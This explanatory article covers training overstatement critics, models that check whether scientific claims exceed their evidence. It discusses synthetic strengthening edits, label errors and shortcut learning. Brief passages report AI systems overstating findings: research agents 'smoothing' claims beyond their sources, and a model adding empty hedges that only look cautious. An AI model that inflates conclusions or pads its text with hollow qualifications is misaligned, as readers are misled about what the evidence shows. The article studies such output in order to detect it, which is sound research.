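# Training Overstatement Critics on Synthetically Strengthened Claims

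## What an overstatement critic does and why it is trained on edited claims

An overstatement critic is a language model that reads a claim together with its evidence and judges whether the claim is worded more strongly than the evidence allows. Its output may be a score, a label or a written criticism. Peer reviewers do the same job when they ask an author to tone down a conclusion. Researchers also call this fault overclaiming or exaggeration, and a closely related fault in medicine is called spin.

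At least one such critic already exists for machine-learning papers. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that takes a sentence from a paper's abstract or introduction and searches the rest of the paper for the passages, tables and figures that bear on it. The system then returns a score between 0 (well stated) and 1 (clearly overstated), with a short justification.

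A small change of wording can alter how strong a claim is. Li, Zhang and Yu (2017), in *An NLP Analysis of Exaggerated Claims in Science News*, collected headlines from one day in April 2017, when many outlets reported the same study of how exercise habits spread between people. Medscape wrote "Exercise may be contagious", while the press release from MIT's business school had "Turns out exercise is contagious". Almost the only difference is the verb.

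### The basic terms, with an invented example

In an invented study, a researcher gives 120 nurses at one hospital a questionnaire, once. Fifty report walking for at least half an hour every day, and 15 of them (30%) report poor sleep. Of the other 70, 35 (50%) report poor sleep. The gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of gaps that fit the data) from about 3 to 37 points. The researcher concludes, "Among nurses at this hospital, daily walking may be associated with fewer reports of poor sleep."

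That sentence is the *claim*. James and colleagues count as a claim any sentence that clearly presents an original finding or result central to the paper. Bleuze's *Analysing claims in NLP research*, a master's thesis on natural language processing papers, uses a broader definition. It includes any statement important enough to an informed reader that misleading wording could deceive them, such as a promise to release a dataset. The *evidence* is whatever in the study bears on the claim. Here that means the four counts, the confidence interval and the design (one survey, at one place, in which nobody told any nurse to walk).

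The word "may" is a *hedge*, a word or phrase that lowers the writer's commitment to a claim. A *booster*, such as "clearly" or "proves", raises it. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) cites the linguist Ken Hyland and describes both as ways academic authors show how confident they are in a claim.

*Claim strength* is how much a claim asserts in certainty, causality and scope. An edit can strengthen one of these without changing the others. For example, the original claim might be "Daily walking may be associated with fewer reports of poor sleep among nurses at this hospital." Changing "may be" to "is" makes the claim more certain. Changing "may be associated with fewer" to "may reduce" keeps the hedge but turns an association into a possible cause. Replacing "nurses at this hospital" with "adults" widens the scope.

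A claim's *warranted strength* is the greatest strength that the given evidence supports, and a claim that goes beyond it is an *overstatement*. Suppose a press officer shortens the authors' sentence to "Among nurses at this hospital, daily walking reduces poor sleep." The survey cannot support that claim, because nurses who sleep well may have more energy for walks, and night shifts may keep nurses from both sleeping well and walking.

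Thelwall separates epistemic certainty (how far the evidence supports a claim) from linguistic certainty (how strongly the author words it). A claim is overstated when its linguistic certainty exceeds its epistemic certainty. Confident wording is therefore not a fault in itself, and a mathematician who has a proof can correctly write "proves".

A hedge doesn't guarantee a good fit either. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked twelve language models to revise 77 paragraphs from older computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted a further 7.9%. Two PhD students compared its rewrites with the full papers and found that the retractions mostly corrected real overstatement, while most of the added qualifications they checked gave a careful reader no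 information. Real corrections and empty qualifications both make a text sound more cautious, and the students could tell them apart only by going back to the papers, as a critic must also do.

### Overstated claims and false claims

An overstated claim can be true. Walking may well improve nurses' sleep, and a large trial might one day show that it does, but the invented survey would still not have shown it. A fact-checker with access to that trial should mark "daily walking reduces poor sleep" as supported, while an overstatement critic that has only the survey should flag the claim as overstated.

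Bleuze distinguishes fact-checking, which tests whether a claim is true, from overclaiming detection, which tests its adequacy, or whether it fits the work behind it. James and colleagues observe that the claims they study are "rarely outright false" but still exceed the evidence. Thelwall uses the term "weak hallucination" for a correct finding that a language model relays with too much confidence.

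Ordinary fact-checking systems handle overstatement badly because they sort claims into supported, refuted and not enough evidence. Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, argues that these verdicts miss subtle changes to findings on their way into the news. He proposes instead to pair texts about the same finding and measure what changed between them.

Some direct evidence suggests that confidence and accuracy are separate properties. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) defines an overclaim as a statement that exaggerates scope, exclusivity or certainty, and distinguishes it from a claim that nobody can verify. Across 15,000 paragraphs from six language models, the confidence of the wording did not correlate with factual accuracy. This evidence is limited because an automatic tool rated confidence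 from 1 to 6 and the models' averages cluster near 4.8, which leaves little variation for accuracy to correlate with.

### A four-step scale of causal strength

Research on science news has mostly measured one component of strength, causality, for which it has a standard scale. In a 2014 study of health press releases, Petroc Sumner and colleagues sorted claims into seven levels. Li and colleagues reduced these to four by dropping a level with only two examples, merging ambiguous wording such as "linked with" into correlation, and merging "may cause" with "can cause" because journalists do not seem to distinguish them. Yu, Li and Wang (2019), in *Detecting Causal Language Use in Science Findings*, then applied a four-step scale to 3,061 sentences from the conclusions of medical abstracts.

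In the table, the published example for "no relationship" comes from Li and colleagues' data, and the other three come from Yu and colleagues. The last column has reworded versions of the invented claim.

| Step | Content of the claim | Published example | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relationship | The two things are unrelated | Caesarean sections by clinical officers do "not result in a significant increase" in deaths | Daily walking is unrelated to poor sleep |
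| Correlational | The two things go together, with no statement of cause | Taller men "have an elevated risk of high-grade prostate cancer" | Daily walking is associated with fewer reports of poor sleep |
| Conditional causal | One thing changes the other, with an element of doubt | A gene variant "might contribute to an increased risk of breast cancer" | Daily walking may reduce poor sleep |
| Directly causal | One thing changes the other | Nutrition classes for caregivers "improved child dietary diversity" | Daily walking reduces poor sleep |

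Li and colleagues reserve the bottom step for explicit denials of a relationship, whereas Yu and colleagues also put there any sentence that mentions no relationship, such as a remark about a study's limitations. A denial can be an overstatement even though it ranks lowest, because a small study that finds no difference has not shown that there is none.

The scale also doesn't measure scope, so a claim can go from covering one hospital to covering all adults without changing step. Nor does it have a separate step for a hedged correlation, so the original sentence in the invented example counts as correlational whether it says "may be associated" or "is associated".

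Most importantly, the scale grades only wording. Judging whether a claim is overstated also requires a limit on how strong the wording can be, which the study's design can set. A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, is designed to test causes, while an observational study like the nurses' survey tests associations.

Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, use the paper's abstract as the limit instead. They give both the press release and the abstract a step on the scale, and the press release exaggerates if its step is higher. This is easy to compute, but it compares the press release with the abstract's wording, not with the paper's evidence, so a press release that faithfully copies an overstated abstract is not counted as an exaggeration.

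Yu and colleagues ran a classifier over the conclusions of about 38,000 observational studies and found some directly causal language in 32.4% of them. Thelwall had a language model rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the discussion section was the most cautious part, so a critic that sees only the abstract will often start from an inflated version of the finding. Thelwall used only one model and did not compare its ratings with human ones.

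### Why natural examples are scarce

*Natural overstatement*, which a person or model produced without being asked to, is hard to collect and label for training a critic. Wright and Augenstein point out that popular articles very rarely link to the paper they describe, and that labelling exaggeration takes expert knowledge of the subject. They used 663 pairs of press releases and abstracts that experts had already labelled in two earlier studies. The press release matched the abstract's strength in 406 pairs, played the finding down in 113 and exaggerated it in only 144. When they trained a model in the ordinary way on 100 of the pairs, it mostly learned to guess the most common label.

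Overstated claims may be a minority even where people most expect them. The University of Michigan's *Journalists tend to temper, not exaggerate, scientific claims, U-M study shows* reports that annotators noted the certainty of more than 1,500 findings in papers and in news stories about them, and that journalists tended to lower it. The press-release work looked at a different kind of text and at causality more than certainty, so the two results need not conflict. Both mean that someone collecting training data has to read many pairs to find one positive example.

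Overstatement is also hard to label. James and colleagues call it "inherently graded" and accept that competent judges can disagree about it, so they trained on every annotator's score instead of a majority vote. Educated readers can fail even at the simpler task of telling a correlational claim from a causal one, as two graduate students did when Li and colleagues gave them about 50 hard cases.

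Conventions also differ. Yu and colleagues found that authors from different countries use causal language at different rates, which they say challenges the idea of a shared standard. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) follows this up by testing, in more than 91,000 abstracts, whether causal wording is associated with factors such as authors' country, gender and publication history. If such habits shape what authors write, they may also shape what annotators accept, so two careful experts could label the same sentence differently.

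The last obstacle is the amount of evidence. An annotator has to read the paper, including its tables and figures, to judge whether the abstract overstates a result. The dataset of James and colleagues holds 10,641 claims from 872 papers and about 682,000 pieces of text, tables and figures, or about 64 per claim, some relevant to the claim and some not. This was too much for a team of experts to read, so James and colleagues used eight language models as annotators and had two human evaluators check 30 claims each. Bleuze likewise thought that asking several experts about every pair of claim and evidence would be ideal but unrealistic at scale.

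### The synthetic method in outline

Editing avoids this problem because whoever turns a cautious claim into a bold one knows which words changed and that the change made the claim stronger. It also takes little effort to make thousands of such claims. Fact-checking research has already used this approach. Bleuze notes that the claims in FEVER, a widely used dataset, were written by altering sentences from Wikipedia. The method has five steps when applied to overstatement.

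1. **Collect hedged claims.** Each comes with its evidence, and the authors should have worded it with care, since an original that already overstates its result would spoil the comparison.
2. **Strengthen them.** A person or a language model edits each claim to assert more than it did. If the edit changes as few words as possible, the original and the *strengthened claim* form a *minimal pair*. (Tampering, a related technique, inserts known flaws of any kind into a text.)
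3. **Label the results.** A strengthened claim is an overstatement only if it exceeds the warranted strength. Changing "may be associated" to "is associated" in the nurses' claim makes it stronger, yet the survey did find an association at that hospital. Changing it to "reduces" goes too far.
4. **Train the critic.** It sees claims with their evidence and learns to produce the right label, score or criticism.
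5. **Test it.** The critic first faces edited claims that it did not see in training, along with checks for shortcuts, and then natural overstatement.

A model may learn shortcuts because the edits are so regular. If every original in the training set contains "may" and every edited version contains "reduces", a model can label them all correctly without looking at the survey counts. A model that relied on these words would approve a hedged claim that overstates its evidence and flag a plain causal claim from a sound trial. An *edit artifact* is a feature like this, left behind by the editing, that predicts the label without any comparison between the claim and its evidence.

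The central question is whether a critic trained on strengthened claims learns to compare a claim with its evidence or only to recognise traces of the edit. The practical measure is transfer, which is how much of the critic's skill on edited claims remains on naturally occurring overstatement.

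## Deciding when a strengthened claim is an overstatement

The critic's training label has to record whether a claim is stronger than its evidence warrants. The label should not depend on whether anyone edited the claim or whether it contains a hedge.

To state the rule more exactly, let *p* be a claim's content, *c* the certainty of its wording and *E* the evidence. The evidence supports certainty only up to a limit, *w(p, E)*, which depends on the content. A claim is overstated when *c* > *w(p, E)*. In the invented survey of 120 nurses, the limit is fairly high for "nurses at this hospital who walk daily report less poor sleep" and low for "walking reduces poor sleep".

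An edit can strengthen a claim by raising *c*, or by replacing *p* with a more demanding content *p′*, such as a causal or broader one. Evidence cannot support *p′* with more certainty than *p*, so *w(p′, E)* ≤ *w(p, E)*. Either kind of edit moves the claim closer to the limit of what the evidence supports, and we can only tell how close the original was by checking the evidence.

### The four cases

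The original claim may be sound or already overstated, and the edited version may stay within the evidence or go beyond it. The table illustrates these four combinations with the nurses' survey. Its last column shows the result of naive labelling, in which every original is labelled sound and every edited version overstated.

| Original | Edited version | Correct labels | Naive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
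| Among nurses at this hospital, daily walking may be associated with fewer reports of poor sleep | Among nurses at this hospital, daily walking reduces poor sleep | Sound, then overstated | Both right |
| The same sentence | Among nurses at this hospital, daily walking is associated with fewer reports of poor sleep | Both sound | Edited version wrong |
| Daily walking may cure insomnia in adults | Daily walking cures insomnia in adults | Both overstated | Original wrong |
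| Daily walking may cure insomnia in adults | Nurses at this hospital who walk daily report less poor sleep | Overstated, then sound | Both wrong |

The top row is the pair the synthetic method aims to produce. The row below it is a *warranted strengthening*, because the survey did find an association and the author was more cautious than necessary. Such pairs may be common where a language model has revised the originals, since models often add qualifications with no basis in the paper.

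The insomnia claim overstates its evidence even with the hedge "may". The survey asked nurses at one hospital whether they slept poorly, and it did not diagnose or treat anyone. Removing "may" makes the overstatement worse, but the original claim already deserved a flag.

The bottom row cannot occur if the edit only strengthens the claim. If *c* already exceeds *w(p, E)*, a version that is at least as certain and at least as demanding also exceeds its own limit. A pair of this kind therefore points to a faulty edit. This edit removed the hedge but also replaced a cure with an association and all adults with one hospital's nurses. A language model asked to "sound more confident" could easily make this kind of edit.

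### What naive labels cost

Suppose a team collects 1,000 hedged claims and successfully strengthens each one. Of the originals, 150 were so cautious that their strengthened versions are still warranted, and another 100 were already overstated. If the team labels every original as warranted and every strengthened version as overstated, it mislabels 150 strengthened versions and 100 originals, or 250 of 2,000 texts (12.5%).

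An error rate of 12.5% is enough to rank a bad critic above a good one. The table compares a hypothetical critic that judges the evidence perfectly with one that only checks whether the hedge is missing.

| Critic | Score on naive labels | Score on correct labels | Score on correct labels, 250 affected pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the evidence perfectly | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Notices only the missing hedge | 100% | 87.5% | 50% |

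Training on the naive labels would penalise a model each time it judged one of the 250 texts correctly, and the team would pick the worse critic if it used the same labels for testing.

The pattern of the errors does more damage than their number. If annotators had flipped 12.5% of the correct labels at random, the perfect reader would again score about 87.5%, but the hedge-spotter would drop to about 78%, so the better critic would still score higher. Naive errors all occur where the wording and the evidence suggest different labels, so each one rewards the shortcut of judging by the wording.

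For the same reason, the 250 affected pairs are worth relabelling and keeping. Both texts in each pair deserve the same label, although only one has lost its hedge. Discarding these pairs would make the labels more accurate, but the hedge-spotter would label all of the remaining 750 pairs correctly.

The figures of 150 and 100 are invented, and the true shares will depend on the field and how the team picks its claims.

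### Labels from a panel of models

James and colleagues had no edits to guide their labelling, because they took their claims directly from published drafts. Their paper, RIGOURATE, published in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026, draws its claims from papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, 659 to ICLR and 213 to NeurIPS. They kept only papers to which every reviewer had given the same overall score. This makes the reviews more consistent but excludes papers that divided reviewers, where overstatement may be hardest to judge.

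Eight models annotated the claims, and five of them could also read figures. Each model first decided which sentences in the abstract and introduction presented the paper's own findings, and then which passages, tables and figures supported each claim. A majority vote settled both questions. Each model then scored every claim from 0 to 1, first with the paper's evidence alone and then again with each peer review added. The training set has about 160,000 scores for 6,449 claims, roughly 25 per claim. For the validation and test sets, James and colleagues averaged the scores.

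Adding a peer review raised the score by 0.028 on average, with a median change of 0.005. About 51% of scores rose, 33% fell and 16% stayed the same. Claims that had first scored below 0.3 mostly rose, and claims that had scored above 0.7 mostly fell. James and colleagues read this as a calibration effect, but some of it may be regression to the mean, because extreme scores tend to move towards the middle when a noisy measurement is repeated. Scoring each claim twice without a review would have shown how much. The models' scores also agreed more with the reviews included, but even a mistaken review could have had that effect, because all the models were given the same one.

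The human check was small. Two evaluators with PhD-level knowledge each rated 30 claims on a five-point scale, and James and colleagues sorted the automatic scores into five bins to compare them with these ratings. Krippendorff's alpha between the human and automatic scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This does not measure how well the two evaluators agreed with each other, so we can't tell how close 0.62 is to the best a machine could do.

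Even if the two evaluators rated entirely different claims, they covered at most 60 of the 10,641, or about 0.6%. James and colleagues also drew the claims from the full range of scores, which tends to raise agreement because clearly overstated claims are easy to tell from clearly sound ones. The check suggests that the panel's scores broadly follow expert judgement, but it is too small to show whether the panel errs on particular kinds of claim, such as causal ones or those that rest on a figure. James and colleagues tested whether any single model dominated the panel and found that removing one changed the average score by less than 0.02, though all eight models could still share an error.

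### What fine-tuning added

James and colleagues then trained smaller models on these scores. They measured success with the concordance correlation coefficient,

CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²),

where ρ is the ordinary correlation between the critic's scores and the reference scores, the σs are their standard deviations and the μs their means. It equals 1 only if the two sets of scores match exactly. A critic whose scores follow the reference perfectly but are always 0.2 too high has a correlation of 1, yet if both standard deviations are also 0.2, its concordance is only 0.67.

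| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on text | Fine-tuned on text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.323 | 0.529 | 0.578 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.106 | 0.418 | 0.479 |
| LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B | 0.088 | 0.230 | 0.317 |

The best models without fine-tuning, among them OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, reached 0.493, so training made a small open model score higher than much larger ones. However, the reference is the panel's average, so a model with a perfect score would also reproduce the panel's mistakes. One of the eight annotators was a larger Qwen3-VL model, so part of the small Qwen model's lead over the other two may come from its similarity to that annotator.

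In the last column, all three models gained 0.05 to 0.09 from images. Since images change the evidence but not the wording of the claim, this suggests that the models used some information from the figures and tables. James and colleagues do not report a run in which the model saw only the claim, so we can't tell how much of the remaining score comes from the evidence.

### A case study with fixed evidence

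The paper's closest experiment to the synthetic method is a case study in which James and colleagues took a claim from an earlier paper by one of the team and rewrote it by hand at several strengths. The earlier paper is about how embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words and sentences, move during training. The fine-tuned Qwen model scored each version of the claim against the same evidence, the 20 most relevant sentences the team's system could find.

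| Version of the claim, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Observations "suggest" that movement towards the origin is one of several processes that organise the space | 0.1 |
| "We find" that the space moves towards the origin and that more areas are now better defined | 0.2 |
| Analyses "indicate" a "consistent" inward movement, which "clarifies" under-represented regions | 0.6 |
| "We formally prove" that embeddings converge at the origin | 0.85 |

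The scores rise with the strength of the wording, but the opening verb alone doesn't determine the order. The claim with "indicate" scored 0.6 and the one with "we find" scored 0.2, even though "indicate" is more cautious. The model's justification for the top score is that the evidence consists of observations and plots with no formal proof, which is the right reason.

Four sentences about one paper can only illustrate the method. The rewrites also change more than strength, since "one of several processes" and "under-represented regions" each add new content. Because the evidence never changes, a model could produce the same order from the wording alone. A useful further test, which James and colleagues did not try, would keep "we formally prove" and add a valid proof to the evidence. The score should then fall towards zero.

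### Which words go with a high score

In an appendix to the same paper, James and colleagues examined which kinds of confident wording go with high overstatement scores, using a 2021 tool by Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens that marks separate aspects of certainty in a sentence. Claims with higher scores expressed more certainty about probability ("will", "guaranteed"), extent ("fully", "completely") and number (exact or absolute quantities), but slightly less certainty in framing, which is carried by verbs such as "show" and "demonstrate".

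Replacing "suggests" with "demonstrates" is probably the most obvious way to strengthen a claim, and it changes the claim's framing. A critic trained only on such swaps would treat "demonstrates" as a warning sign, but in these papers the word was, if anything, slightly less common among the claims the panel scored as most overstated. James and colleagues also found that most claims use confident language and few express uncertainty, so a critic trained on pairs with a hedge on one side would find few hedges in real machine-learning abstracts. Both findings rest on scores from the panel's eight models, which may differ from experts in what they treat as overstatement.

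### Binary, ordinal and continuous labels

A binary label (sound or overstated) is the simplest to collect and to train on, but it depends on where the labeller draws the line. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) scored conclusions in reports that AI systems write after searching many documents, using a scale from 1 to 5 for how far each conclusion exceeds its sources. A score of 3 means material overstatement and 4 means severe. On one set of research questions, about 60% of the conclusions by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 3 or more, but only about 6% scored 4 or more. Raising the cut-off from 3 to 4 would therefore change a training set built from these 435 claims from mostly overstated to almost entirely sound.

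Ordinal labels, such as this five-point scale, record how overstated a claim is and let the cut-off be chosen later. Two people who independently scored 73 claims gave the same score to 58% of them and were within one point of each other on 96%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how bad an overstatement is, which a binary label turns into opposite labels when a claim is near the cut-off. When Singha Roy and colleagues set the cut-off at 3, only 62% of the claims that their automatic judge scored 3 or higher also got 3 or higher from the annotator they compared it with.

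Continuous scores, like those of James and colleagues, can reflect small changes in wording, so they suit minimal pairs. But values such as 0.4 and 0.6 have no fixed meaning, and the instructions to the eight models described only the two ends of the scale and the direction in between. Averaging also hides disagreement. If half the panel scores a claim 0.1 and half scores it 0.9, the average is 0.5, the same as for a claim that everyone finds moderately overstated.

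A fourth option is to label only the order within a pair, marking the edited version as more overstated than the original, or at least as overstated. This label is correct whenever the edit strengthens the claim, so it avoids the 250 errors in the example above. But the order is the same whatever the evidence contains, so a critic can learn it without reading the evidence. Predicting absolute labels does require reading the evidence, though those labels are harder to get right.

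### How the label depends on the evidence shown

Two careful labellers can also disagree because they read different parts of the paper. Suppose the abstract of the nurses' study mentions a single survey but gives no counts, while the results section gives the counts and the confidence interval. Suppose also that a methods appendix reports that the researcher tested 20 habits and only the interval for walking excluded zero. When no real differences exist, about one in 20 such intervals excludes zero by chance, so the appendix weakens the case for any association.

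| Claim about nurses at this hospital | Abstract only | Abstract and results | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking may be associated with less poor sleep | Cannot tell | Sound | Sound |
| Walking is associated with less poor sleep | Cannot tell | Sound | Overstated |
| Walking reduces poor sleep | Overstated | Overstated | Overstated |

Only the causal claim gets the same label however much of the paper the labeller reads, because a single survey could not support it whatever the numbers were. A labeller who stops at the results section would consider changing "may be" to "is" warranted, but one who reads on would consider it an overstatement. A dataset should therefore record what each labeller saw, and the critic should see the same material.

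Some labelling schemes count a claim as an overstatement if it is stronger than the matching claim elsewhere. Wright and Augenstein compare a press release with the abstract. Bleuze proposes comparing how certain a claim sounds in the abstract, introduction or conclusion with how certain it sounds in the body of the paper. She assumes that very uncertain claims will not be overclaims. She presents this as a practical substitute, since better evidence might mean checking the results, consulting other papers or asking experts. It would miss hedged overclaims such as "may cure insomnia", and any claim that the authors inflate equally in every section.

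Choosing passages by whether they support the claim can hide evidence against it. James and colleagues asked their models for sentences that support the claim, so a result that counts against it could be left out before scoring began. Singha Roy and colleagues instead run two searches, one for support and one for anything that qualifies, limits or contradicts the claim. In their main example, an AI-written report concludes that one approach to image generation looks more promising than a rival. A paper it cites reports that the approach won in a human evaluation, but a table in the same paper shows the rival ahead on a standard benchmark. A labeller who saw only the supporting passage would call the conclusion sound.

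Evidence can also be missing altogether. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) tests a system that checks whether studies of climate policy justify the assumptions behind their causal conclusions. In a small test with 11 inserted flaws, the system found eight and raised no false alarms. The other three were omissions, where the search returned no relevant passage and the system answered "unknown". Giving it the right section led it to flag those three as well, and a version that received the full test text found all 11.

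### A labelling procedure

Given these problems, people or models should probably label each text against the evidence before working out the label of the pair.

1. Fix the evidence before labelling, include passages that count against the claim, and record which parts of the paper the labeller will see.
2. Ask the labeller to write down the strongest sentence that the evidence supports on the claim's topic. Doing this first keeps the claim's own wording from setting the standard.
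3. Show the original and the edited version separately, in random order and mixed with claims from other papers, without saying which is which.
4. For each text, ask for one of three answers: within the evidence, beyond the evidence, or cannot tell. If it goes beyond, ask by how much on a short ordinal scale, and whether the fault lies in certainty, causality or scope.
5. Combine the two answers into a pair label, as in the table below.
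6. Have a second person label a sample, and keep both sets of answers.

| Original | Edited version | Pair label | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within | Beyond | Created overstatement | One sound and one overstated example |
| Within | Within | Warranted strengthening | Two sound examples |
| Beyond | Beyond | Overstated original | Two overstated examples |
| Beyond | Within | Faulty edit | Repair or discard |
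| Cannot tell for either text | Any | Cannot tell | Find more evidence or set aside |

The annotator instructions in *StatefulDiscovery* (2026), a paper on automated scientific discovery, are a good checklist for the comparison in step 4. Annotators check whether the claim's direction matches the evidence, whether its numbers, variables and groups appear in the evidence, and whether the evidence covers the stated scope. They mark a claim down for turning an association into a cause or ignoring an important negative result, but not for being unimportant. That last rule matters because hedged originals can look weak next to a bold rewrite.

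Labellers should answer "cannot tell" only when the evidence is missing or unreadable. If two labellers have read the same complete evidence and still disagree, the claim is borderline, and their two answers are more informative than a shared "cannot tell". There should also be a limit on how often labellers can use "cannot tell", because if they choose it for every hard claim, the critic will train only on easy ones.

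Following all six steps for thousands of pairs would bring back much of the work that editing was supposed to avoid. A team can at least estimate how many pairs are mislabeled by applying the steps to a random sample. If 30 of 200 sampled pairs turn out to be warranted strengthenings, the share in the whole set is probably between 10% and 20%. The sample doesn't show which of the remaining pairs are mislabeled, so someone still has to relabel those pairs or choose edits that produce claims the study's design can't support, such as a causal claim from a single survey.

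## Choosing claims and strengthening them with small edits

The best source claims for this method are hedged, central to the paper and backed by evidence readers can locate. A hedged claim leaves room for strengthening, whereas an unhedged one such as "daily walking reduces poor sleep" has little certainty or causality left to add. A central finding usually has its own table or passage in the results, but the evidence for a remark about earlier work is in other papers.

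Models can do much of the searching for claims and evidence. James and colleagues checked samples of their panel's work by hand. The models had correctly identified whether a sentence was the authors' own claim in over 98% of 200 cases, and had correctly matched claims with evidence in over 91% of 100 cases.

Liao and colleagues used only papers that first appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so that no chatbot had helped write them. The same cut-off would suit a collection of hedged claims, because it would exclude the redundant qualifications that recent models add.

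Teams also need a reason to think the original claim is sound. *MuSciClaims* (2025), a test set of claims paired with scientific figures, assumes that published articles support their claims. That assumption is risky here because abstracts often overstate their results.

### What selection does to the data

Authors tend to hedge where their evidence is weak, so a collection of hedged claims will probably be based on many small surveys and few large trials. After editing, every bold claim in the training set rests on evidence that warrants caution. Unless the team adds bold claims with strong evidence, the training set will have no examples of justified bold claims.

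Hedges are rare in machine-learning abstracts, and discussion sections tend to be cautious. A team that collects hedged sentences will therefore take many from discussions, even though it may want the critic mainly for abstracts.

Requiring evidence that someone can locate also excludes claims that are overstated because of limited experiments or missing methodological detail, since these have little evidence to find. James and colleagues list both problems among the reasons why a claim is overstated.

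### Types of edit

The table shows each type of edit applied to the claim about nurses, "Among nurses at this hospital, daily walking may be associated with fewer reports of poor sleep." Two of the edits need a phrase that this sentence lacks, so the table adds one.

| Edit | Change to the claim | What it raises | Trace in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a hedge | "may be associated" becomes "is associated" | Certainty | Plain |
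| Raise a modal verb | "may be associated" becomes "must be associated" | Certainty | Plain |
| Add a booster | "may be associated" becomes "is clearly associated" | Certainty | Plain |
| Upgrade the kind of support | "We observe that daily walking is associated" becomes "We prove that daily walking is associated" | Certainty | Plain |
| Turn correlation into cause | "may be associated with fewer reports" becomes "may reduce reports" | Causality | Moderate |
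| Widen the population | "nurses at this hospital" becomes "nurses" | Scope | Almost none |
| Widen the conditions | "daily walking" becomes "walking" | Scope | Almost none |
| Drop an attribution | "fewer reports of poor sleep" becomes "less poor sleep" | Certainty | Almost none |
| Drop a date | "In March, nurses who walked daily reported" becomes "Nurses who walk daily report" | Scope | Slight, in the tense |

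Anyone with a list of hedges and boosters can spot the edits marked "plain" without reading the survey. "Reduce" is not on that list, but a classifier trained only on claims would soon learn that causal verbs predict the label. "Among nurses" is as ordinary as "among nurses at this hospital", and only the study's methods show which one fits.

A dropped attribution is easy to overlook. The nurses reported their own sleep and nobody measured it, so "less poor sleep" without an attribution presents their answers as established fact.

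Several of these edits shorten the sentence, so a model that sees both versions could pick out the strengthened one by its length. Mixing in edits that widen the claim and lengthen the sentence, such as replacing "nurses at this hospital" with "nurses at hospitals around the world", makes length a less reliable clue.

Real scope errors can be hard to detect. *From RAG to Reality* (Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov, 2025) describes an entry in SciHal, a competition to detect unsupported claims in AI-written answers to research questions. One claim stated that all water sources are "likely" contaminated with antibiotics at harmful levels, but the cited abstracts covered only engineered aquatic environments. All three systems compared in the paper accepted the claim as supported. Looking for missing hedges would not have caught the error, because the claim already contained one.

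A team needs to prune a list of fact-checking edits before using it to train an overstatement critic. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) alters roughly 60% of the claims in its test set with 19 strategies. Overgeneralisation and presenting old information as current, which resembles dropping a date, both belong in a set of strengthening edits. Wrong locations and invented details do not, because they make a claim false rather than stronger, and neither does minimisation, which understates the claim. A critic trained on all 19 strategies would learn to find errors in general, and only a small part of them would be overstatements.

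### Rules, human editors and language models

A rule can replace "may be" with "is" in thousands of sentences with almost no effort, and the team knows exactly what changed. But rules reuse the same few words, so the critic can easily learn to detect those words instead of overstatement. Rules also work badly for changing a claim's scope. A program can delete "at this hospital" but can't easily distinguish "in mice", which limits a finding, from "in fact", which does not.

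One compromise is to let a program choose the place and a model choose the words. *Beware of deception* (Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) used this approach in the opposite direction, to turn false and half-true political claims into true ones. It masked selected words and trained the language model T5 to fill the gaps, using the evidence as context. It reports success on 85% of claims. The same design could mask "may be associated with" and fill the gap with something stronger, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. The model would need examples of strengthening, since it would no longer be copying the answer from the evidence.

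Human editors vary their wording more and understand what a phrase does in context. The *MuSciClaims* annotators altered supported claims freely, and three annotators then agreed that every altered claim contradicted its original. Annotators would probably agree less often about overstatement, because a contradiction is easier to recognise than a claim that goes somewhat too far. Human editing is slow, and an editor who has to strengthen hundreds of claims may start reusing the same phrases.

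Researchers usually use language models to build large sets, but a vague instruction gives the models too much freedom. In *ScienceJudge*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) give their model a specific operation to perform. Their system checks sentences in AI-generated scientific paragraphs against text, tables and figures, and they built its extra training data in four stages.

1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 read each faulty sentence in the existing training data with its evidence and label, and explained which part of the sentence had departed from the evidence.
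2. The team grouped these explanations into patterns. Each pattern records the part of the sentence affected, the change, and the conditions under which the change produces a given error.
3. A language model applied a pattern to a supported sentence by making one local edit, or abstained if the pattern did not fit.
4. Filters kept an edit only if exactly one sentence had changed and the edit passed checks on length, sentence boundaries and the type of change.

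This bases the edits on errors already present in the data, whereas a hand-written list would reflect what the designers could think of. It also lets the model decline to edit a sentence. A model that must edit every sentence will force changes onto unsuitable ones. For example, a "widen the population" edit can't be applied to a sentence that names no population.

Cai and colleagues audited 100 of the edited sentences by hand and judged 94% clearly valid. The rate was 96% for computer science and AI papers and 88% for papers from other fields, though only 25 sentences came from other fields. Most of the doubtful cases came from widening scope. For example, changing "nurses at this hospital" to "people in stressful jobs" widens the population but also introduces stress, which the survey never measured. Scope edits are the hardest to detect from the wording alone, so they are among the most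 useful for training, but they also need the most checking.

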